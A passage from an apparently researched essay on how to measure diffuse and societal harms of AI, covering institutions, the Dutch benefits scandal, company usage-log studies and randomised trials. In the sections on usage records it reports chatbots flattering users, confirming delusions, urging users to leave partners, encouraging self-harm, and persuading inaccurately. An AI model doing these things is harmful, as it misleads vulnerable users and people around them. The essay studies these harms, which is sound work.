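These changes involve all three forms of diffuse harm. The hours readers lose to empty papers are small harms to many people. Any increase in weak papers would be a statistical harm. Losing a useful sign of quality harms a shared good. Because a dull but well-written paper injures nobody, an injury count would include none of these harms.

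Kusumegi and colleagues also found a benefit. After scientists adopted AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer and slightly less famous papers. This is evidence against the fear that AI leads everyone to the same few well-known works. The finding doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, who studied AI as a research method, not as a tool for searching and writing.

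### Can AI make beliefs more accurate?

Public knowledge also includes what ordinary people believe, and some of the best experiments on this favour AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with a chatbot for three rounds, while a control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

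In one study, conversations with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choosing by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false. The participants responded to evidence despite conspiracy theorists' reputation for ignoring it, probably because they had never met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their particular reasons for believing.

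But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theories, and someone else could instruct it differently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. AI can correct false beliefs, but neither experiment shows whether everyday use makes people's beliefs more or less accurate overall.

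Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI misinformation are overstated. They say that false stories were already cheap to produce and easy to find before AI, and that demand limits their influence. A small minority of people consume most of these stories, while everyone else mostly follows mainstream news. The researchers therefore expect more false stories, or more convincing ones, to change little. The 2024 elections gave this view some support. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year.

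This argument is convincing about propaganda but doesn't cover wrong answers from chatbots. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together isn't looking for misinformation but may get it anyway. Any resulting rise in false beliefs would be a statistical harm that wouldn't appear in any injury count, because hardly anyone can say where a particular belief came from.

Injury counts leave out benefits for the same reason. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the man with bromism, but nobody files a report when a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory or correctly warns them not to take two drugs together. So injury counts could rise while public knowledge improved, or stay flat while it declined.

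## Is AI eroding institutions?

Journals, universities and courts decide much of what a society accepts as true or lawful, so damage to them would reach far beyond the false references that editors miss. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two Boston University law professors, argues that AI is already doing this damage and calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, published a reply in January 2026. Both sides rely mostly on argument and present few measurements.

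### The case that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and unwritten rules of a field such as medicine or law. Hospitals and courts are organisations that put those rules into practice. A hospital could therefore keep its buildings, staff and budget while medicine as an institution decayed, perhaps because doctors had stopped questioning one another's diagnoses. Institutions also need people inside and outside them to believe in their purpose and competence.

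On this account, AI harms institutions in three ways, the first of which concerns expertise. When AI does a task well, staff hand the task over, lose practice and stop teaching it to their successors. When AI does it badly, people have to find and fix the mistakes, or the mistakes reach the public.

The second is that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which someone could object. If an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have risen. The rule that decided her case is inside the software, so she can't argue with it, and the insurer's own staff may not know it. Software also doesn't refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Hartzog and Silbey illustrate what would be lost with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

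The third is isolation. People who consult a chatbot instead of a colleague get less practice at disagreement, and the institution loses some of the loyalty that comes from solving problems together. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received shoddy AI-made work from a colleague. About half saw the colleague as less creative and less capable as a result, and 42% as less trustworthy.

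Hartzog and Silbey say the damage follows from using AI as its makers intend, so they have little faith in ethics principles or guardrails. They want bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with electoral reform and local action. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how modest these remedies look compared with the problem, and the case for AI tools built for one institution. If such tools can work, the damage depends on design and is not inevitable.

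Hartzog and Silbey wrote that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, but AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. This doesn't undermine the essay's argument about expertise, because better AI gives people more reason to stop doing the work themselves.

### Perlman's question

Perlman's main objection is that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks "relative to what?" He thinks they implicitly compare it with institutions as they ought to be, in which courts hold the powerful to account and universities inquire freely. Real institutions often fall short of this. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile for some time, but in Perlman's view they don't examine how bad the existing problems are or when AI might ease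 them.

Perlman's strongest example is legal help. An AI tool that makes mistakes is worse than a competent lawyer, but many people have no lawyer. In a 2022 survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction alone, flawed advice should therefore be compared with no advice. Perlman wants people to weigh the benefits of each AI use against its harm to the institution. He thinks forecasts of doom and utopia are both too simple.

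The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. He noted that Perlman's school is adopting AI enthusiastically and that Perlman had disclosed using the chatbot Claude to draft much of the text. Horwitz described Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Hartzog and Silbey are closer to the precautionary principle, which recommends acting on incomplete evidence when the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz thought the baseline question "somewhat beside the point", because Hartzog and Silbey are writing about how people in an institution work together, not what it produces.

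Perlman is right that a claim of damage needs a baseline, but his example doesn't show whether AI left the court better off. A tenant could file a better defence with AI while the court received more filings than its staff could read, so someone would have to measure both effects.

Some of the claims in this dispute are testable and others are not.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Staff lose skill when AI does the work | Test the same people without AI, before and after its introduction |
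| Repairing AI's errors cancels the time saved | Time the whole task, including corrections |
| People cannot contest automated decisions | Count the decisions that give reasons, and the appeals that succeed |
| AI isolates colleagues | Introduce it in some teams before others and compare them |
| AI helps people who have no lawyer | Give some litigants access at random and compare their results |
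| AI will destroy institutions | None, without a date and a definition of destruction |

The first claim has some support from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If AI did cause it, the missed growths are a statistical harm.

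### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Hartzog and Silbey give their most serious example in a footnote. Citing the book *AI Snake Oil*, they say AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud. The usual estimate is that the tax office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and the algorithm played a smaller part than the footnote suggests.

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance and checks their claims later. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the office treated this condition as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a payment of a few hundred euros might have to return the whole year's allowance. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

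In 2013 the Dutch tax office introduced a self-learning model that gave applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials saw the score but not the reasons for it. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

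Officials used the model to select whom to examine, but handled the cases themselves. They treated missing paperwork as fraud and sometimes acted against everyone who used the same childcare agency. In one case they stopped the allowances of about 300 families at once. Parliament had passed the strict law, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the tax office's reading of it until October 2019. The false accusations began eight years before the model was in use.

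Without the model, officials would have picked files in some other way and demanded the same repayments. The model therefore probably affected who suffered more than how many did, because it put foreign nationals first in line. This is a judgement that can't be tested. The affair does fit Hartzog and Silbey's point about decisions, since an official who has a score without reasons can't explain it to a parent, and the parent can't rebut it. But an all-or-nothing rule applied by hand left parents nearly as helpless.

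### What the compensation missed

From the end of 2020, the government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, at first after only a light check. Nearly 70,000 people have applied, and the government has recognised more than 40,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. If so, the state paid them at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer for help. The finance ministry answered that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file, which the government does not intend to do. The official count of victims could therefore be wrong by about half, even though it determined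 who received compensation.

The compensation work is unfinished. One foundation that handles claims for extra compensation completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

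Some of those children had gone into foster care or institutions. The government had promised to review all such cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it will not do so for now. Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that affected families were no more likely to lose a child to care than similar families who had not been accused. This is evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out that the affair played a part in a particular family's case.

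All these payments and rulings concern accused parents and their children. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded more broadly that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed legislators and judges as well as officials, and the cabinet resigned the following month. No list of victims includes parents who have valid claims but no longer apply for fear of a debt, or people who drop good appeals because the courts sided with the tax office for so long. This is societal harm in Smuha's sense, and paying every accused family in full would not repair it.

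The effect on trust is hard to measure even in the Dutch benefits affair. Trust in parliament fell steeply after 2020, but a surge of goodwill from the start of the pandemic was also ending, and the government was in trouble over farm emissions and earthquakes caused by gas extraction. Surveys cannot show how much of the fall was due to the benefits affair, and the algorithm would account for only part of that amount.

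### When submitting is cheaper than checking

An institution can also fail when it receives more text than it can review. Hartzog and Silbey cite Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. AI widens the gap by making plausible text almost effortless to produce, while a person still has to read it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Suppose each paper gets three eight-hour reviews, so that 800 papers take 19,200 hours. If reviewers have no more time than before, each review for 2027 gets less than four hours.

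The programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make every submission public with its authors' names, and require an author to record a video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Most of these rules discourage weak submissions, which seems better than asking reviewers to hurry. But some of the extra papers are probably good, since AI also helps people prove new theorems, and we can't tell how many from the number of submissions alone.

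Courts have a similar problem with invented case law. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six cases made up by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025. These are a tiny fraction of the world's court filings, and as with the incident databases, the list may be growing only because more people are looking. In 2025 two US federal judges also withdrew error-ridden rulings that their staff had drafted with the help of AI.

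A lawyer whose opponent cites a false case can ask the judge to make the opponent pay for the wasted hours, but people whose cases are waiting further back in the queue have no such remedy. A court clerk who spends an hour on each brief gets through 40 in a 40-hour week. If she must also spend 15 minutes per brief looking up every citation, she gets through 32. The parties to the other eight cases wait longer without knowing why, even in weeks when every citation is real, because she still has to check.

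### Better results, weaker staff

Most institutions judge themselves by output, such as cases closed, waiting times and cost per decision. An opinion article in Social Europe, a policy magazine, argues that AI improves these measures, so an institution can look healthy while its staff's own judgement declines. It cites a British government trial in which 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them about 26 minutes a day. Savings like these tempt managers to cut the junior posts that would have produced the next generation of experts.

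For example, a hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month with AI. In the first year the AI gets 60 claims wrong each month and staff catch 40, so 20 wrong decisions go out. By the fourth year the AI has improved and gets only 24 wrong, but the staff are out of practice and catch six, so 18 go out. The office's error rate has fallen slightly, and its costs have probably fallen a lot.

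Then parliament changes the law, and the AI gets 200 claims wrong in a month. In the first year, staff caught two errors in three and would have let about 67 of these through. In the fourth year, they catch one in four and let 150 through. The office lost its ability to catch errors over three years in which every published figure improved, and the loss harmed no claimant until the law changed.

An institution would need different measures to notice in time.

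| Indicator | Sign of lost capacity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per item | Staff spend less time on each paper or claim | Better tools also save time |
| Errors caught | Staff miss more errors that a tester has planted | Without planted errors, the count also falls when the work improves |
| Performance without AI | Staff make more mistakes during an outage or a drill | Some skills may no longer be worth keeping |
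| Public trust | Fewer people accept decisions that go against them | People may distrust a sound institution or trust a bad one |

Airport security software already routinely inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. Airlines have pilots fly by hand for a similar reason. The article in Social Europe proposes a "dependency index", the gap between what staff achieve with AI and without it. The gap alone is a poor measure because it also widens when the AI improves and staff skills stay the same. Staff performance without AI is a more useful measure, and an office would need to record it before introducing the AI.

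A drill takes staff away from real claims, so an office with a backlog will want to skip it. That may be why so few institutions collect these figures, and without them nobody can say whether most institutions have lost capacity.

### Trust fell before AI

Public trust is the only one of these indicators with a long record, and almost all of its decline came before generative AI. Gallup polls Americans on their confidence in institutions such as Congress, newspapers and the medical system. In 1979, an average of 48% expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence. The average was 27% in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and 28% in 2025. The first years of chatbots therefore had no visible effect on the average, though AI might be holding back a recovery, or its effects might take longer to appear.

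Horwitz thinks respect for roles and hierarchy inside institutions was already weakening, and gives the example of New York Times reporters who revolted against the paper's opinion editor in 2020. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. If he is right, AI's share of the damage could be large but would be hard to isolate.

Lower trust is not always a loss. Dutch parents who stopped trusting the tax office in 2015 were right to do so. People's trust in an institution should match its reliability, and no general survey measures whether it does.

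AI can also make an institution more deserving of trust. Hartzog and Silbey cite a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think AI could make government offices more open and legitimate if particular people remain accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and offices keep AI out of tasks where it would weaken their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that offices under pressure to save money will meet these conditions. The Dutch tax office did not meet the second condition, because its officials could not see the reasons for a score.

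Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a more encouraging case. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in one group, as usual. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and rated each scan's risk, so that most scans needed only one radiologist. The AI group's radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the randomised design makes AI the likely cause. The trial could not show how well the same radiologists would read scans without AI after ten years of using it, which is the question the Polish colonoscopy figures raise.

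## What can AI companies' usage records show?

A chatbot company can learn that its product may be hurting people without waiting for a complaint, because it holds the conversations. It also knows how many there were, which gives it the denominator that drug regulators lack. Outsiders have neither the conversations nor the total. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), researchers estimated how often in a year chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans come to them for support. The OECD's incident monitor had 8 matching cases for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The researchers found no public source with a complete count of such conversations, so they relied on surveys and other indirect evidence.

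### From conversations to a rate

Companies have too many conversations for people to review by hand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it reviews. Companies can instead draw a random sample and have a language model sort it.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyzes its usage records with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, which Claude briefly describes. The tool drops clusters with too few users, and researchers see the descriptions and counts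 but never the conversations.

Rare patterns are hard to count with a classifier, because even a good one makes mistakes. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of a crisis. A classifier finds 560 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 1,000 people. In total it flags about 1,560 users, more than twice the true number.

Human reviewers can correct for this. They read a sample of the flagged cases to estimate *precision*, the share of flags that are right (36% here), and a sample of the rest to estimate *recall*, the share of real cases that the classifier finds (80% here). Then:

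true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

In the example, 0.156% × 0.36 / 0.8 gives the true 0.07%. Recall takes the most work to estimate. The 140 people the classifier missed are among nearly a million unflagged users, so a reviewer would have to check about 7,000 of those users to find one.

Without that correction, the result depends heavily on the classifier. In a Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built four classifiers to detect eight risky chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or urging a user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and ran them on the same 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Depending on the classifier, 0.4% to 3.8% of replies had at least one flag. Akpinar and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as an estimate of how common the behaviours are.

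### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to measure a slow harm from usage records. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the conversations it covers were with Claude, Anthropic's own product.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or push them into ranking economic needs above conservation. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

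A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. They rated reality distortion potential as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They counted disempowerment as *actualised* only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

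The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A more capable model then rated the severity of each. The last column of the table applies the rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues used to illustrate scale.

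| Finding | Share of conversations | At 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

This calculation assumes that the other chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users, though Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary a lot between companies. It still shows why small rates matter. If the rate of severe reality distortion potential rose from 0.076% to 0.086%, this chatbot would have 10,000 more such conversations every day. An incident database would probably miss the increase. Samples of 1.5 million conversations each from before and after the increase would be just large enough to detect it, if the classifier stayed the same.

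An overall rate can also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the risk to everyone else stayed the same.

With about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential, chance alone would move the 0.076% rate by only about 6% of its value either way. Classifier error is a much bigger worry. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, so that figure is little help in judging the severe rate. In a test, the screening model also threw out about 12% of conversations with moderate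 or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise. I would trust the order of magnitude but not the second digit.

Sharma and colleagues regard the actualised rates as a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Classifier errors could also make those rates too high or too low, and the researchers checked the classifier against only a handful of real examples.

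### A rising rate and satisfied users

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the share also rose within those subjects.

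The increase was gradual and roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models could also raise the disempowering share by reducing other complaints. If 4 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes, eliminating 40 of those complaints raises the disempowering share from 4% to 6.7%, even though Claude treats vulnerable users exactly as before.

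Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings than average where they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The high ratings point to a serious problem for any system that relies on complaints, since a person who is pleased to have a delusion confirmed has no reason to report it.

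It could also affect how companies train their models, because many use human ratings to decide which replies to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score replies during training, on 360 invented prompts. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

The most common source of reality distortion potential was *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used the same tool on a million conversations. People asked for advice about their lives in about 6% of them, and Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic in those conversations.

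### OpenAI's estimates

The earlier figure of about half a million users with signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below is based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, the same number The Decoder used.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
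| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and searched its traffic for matches. It acknowledged that its system accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. It did not give the system's precision or recall in the post, so readers can't make the correction described above.

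OpenAI's figures describe users' condition, not harm caused by ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share of users OpenAI reports as showing signs of psychosis or mania. That comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, since many people with schizophrenia would show no sign of it in a week of messages.

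OpenAI's records are better suited to judging its own replies. The company estimated that an update to its model had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, depending on the subject. An incident database could not have measured that improvement, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't measure whether users became healthier as a result.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and gave no new prevalence figures. If the earlier rate of 0.07% still held, that would be about 630,000 people a week, but OpenAI had already warned that its later measurements might not be comparable. Much of the update concerned lawsuits. A company that publishes such rates gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew of a danger, as Google's research did in *Garcia*, so it has a legal reason to publish less.

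### What the records leave out

A conversation log does not record what the user does after closing the app. If OpenAI still had the bromide conversation, it might show a question about replacing chloride, but not that the user then ate bromide for three months. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person from a first odd belief to a lost job. Akpinar and colleagues found some evidence that the sequence of replies matters. In 705 conversations from a study of delusions, a risky behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in a reply if it had appeared in the previous one. They could not say which sequences lead to illness, because the logs contain no diagnoses.

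Usage logs also don't show what would have happened without the AI. Someone who lets Claude write a break-up message might otherwise have written a worse one, asked a friend, or stayed in the relationship. Comparing users who had severe conversations with users who didn't would not show what the AI caused, since a crisis can itself lead to such conversations.

Many of the people affected by conversations with AI never took part in them. In some of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude told users to leave partners it called "toxic" or "narcissistic". If Claude was wrong, the partners suffered too. Economists call an effect like this on people outside a transaction a *spillover*. Anthropic's data doesn't include the partners' side of the story.

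Damage to shared goods is even harder to see in logs. A company could check every reference its chatbot gives against a library catalogue and publish the share that are invented, which would be better than auditing journals years later. But it would not know how many authors pasted the invented references into papers or how many editors caught them. Other shared harms can occur without any harmful conversation. If a million programmers get a correct answer in private and none of them posts it on a forum, a classifier that judges one conversation at a time will rate all million harmless. The definition of situational disempowerment also mostly leaves out lost skills, which count only when someone needs them to perceive the world accurately or act on their values. A benefits office whose staff had forgotten how to check claims might therefore not count.

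### Who can check the company's work

Anthropic chose the definitions, sample and classifier for *Who's in Charge?*, which used Claude to grade Claude's conversations. The company might have preferred lower numbers, though the study reported a rising trend and a possible flaw in how companies train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies could run the same test. Outsiders can use the prompts too, but not on Anthropic's conversations.

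Companies cannot realistically publish the conversations. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), language models can infer traits such as age, education and voting preference from chats even with the names removed. Summaries can also expose private information. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a cluster description that includes an email address next to a question about anxiety medication.

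EU law gives researchers some rights to data from the largest online platforms, but access to chatbot records has mostly depended on what companies offer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the most substantial offer so far, a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the teams may publish findings that embarrass it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

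The teams chose their own questions but had less independence in answering them. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers. It removed or edited clusters covering 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly because those clusters described ways around its safeguards. Most importantly, the researchers could not read any Claude conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat first, and some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

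Anthropic warns that the cluster descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation, so ordinary agreement may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using them to measure how common a harm is. The warning applies to the study's accounts of what typically happens in disempowering conversations, which come from clusters. It applies less to the headline rates, because those come from fixed categories that include "none".

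Outsiders can also test a chatbot by posing as users. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on one such test in October. A test like this can prove that a safeguard fails, but only OpenAI can find out how often it fails for real teenagers. An auditor could check a company's precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations under a confidentiality agreement, but none of the three teams in Anthropic's pilot had permission to do this. Recall would be much harder to check because, at the rates in the example above, an auditor would find only about ten missed cases among 70,000 unflagged users.

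## How can effects on a whole population be measured?

Usage records don't show how people would have fared without AI, and comparing heavy users with light users doesn't reliably show this either. In an Arizona school district, pupils who regularly practised maths with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the regular users may have been keener on maths. A randomised trial removes this problem because chance determines who gets the product. Any large gap that later opens between the groups is probably due to the product.

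Medical trials randomise individual patients, which works because one patient's pill seldom affects another patient. Many AI trials use the same design, but one person's use of AI often affects other people, and a trial that randomises individuals can miss those effects entirely.

### Why a trial of individuals can miss societal harm

Suppose a town has 1,000 programmers who all rely on the same online forum. Without AI, each would score 70 out of 100 on a test of solving problems at work. Researchers give an AI assistant to a random half of them, and it adds 5 points to each user's score. But the users stop answering questions on the forum, which lowers every programmer's score, including the users', by 8 points. If all 1,000 had the assistant, the forum would lose twice as many contributors, which would lower every score by 16 points.

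| Who has the assistant | Users' score | Non-users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 70 |
| Half the town | 67 | 62 |
| Everybody | 59 | – |

The researchers compare 67 with 62 and find a gain of 5 points. This correctly estimates what one programmer gains from the assistant, given what everyone else is doing. But both groups are worse off than before, and giving everybody the assistant would lower each programmer's score by 11 points. The forum's decline lowers both groups' scores equally, so it disappears when the researchers subtract one from the other. To measure this spillover, they would need a second town where nobody has the assistant.

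In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton report a trial with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online platform. Software helped a random group of them improve the writing in their CVs, and that group was 8% more likely to be hired. Some of them probably took jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without the software, so helping everybody might raise hiring by much less than 8%.

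Spillovers can also be good. *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* (Bingley and colleagues, 2026), a study of human tutoring, says that randomising students within schools "differences out any spillover onto classmates". If tutored children help their classmates, the comparison group improves too, so the trial understates the benefit of tutoring.

Researchers can measure spillovers by randomising twice. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon and colleagues, 2013) tested a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. The researchers randomly set the share of jobseekers who would get help in each of 235 areas, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. They could then compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. The scheme's gains came partly from making it harder for other jobseekers to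 find work, and the net benefit was very small. An AI company could run a similar test by giving away premium accounts in different proportions across towns.

### Randomising classes and instructors

A simpler remedy is to randomise groups. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the trial randomly assigned half of the classes to use Google's AI tutor, Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs. The AI classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

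The range of plausible effects was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 37 classmates tell researchers less than 37 unrelated pupils would. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

effective sample = number of pupils / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of pupils in a class and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If *ρ* were 0.2, the 1,763 pupils in Google's study would provide only about as much statistical information as 215 independent pupils. Randomising whole schools would have captured more spillovers, such as pupils passing on tips to friends in other classes, but would have left six schools in each group.

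Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill. A wider gap between strong and weak pupils is an effect on the group that no pupil could report as an injury. It also does not show up in the average.

A trial at the University of Maryland found an effect in the opposite direction. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, students with the assistant received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their recorded participation in online coursework was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker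 statistical support. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

The university's provost had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay. Offering it to everyone first would have left no students without it to compare with.

But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If the whole gap in grades came from that 15%, each of their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1%.

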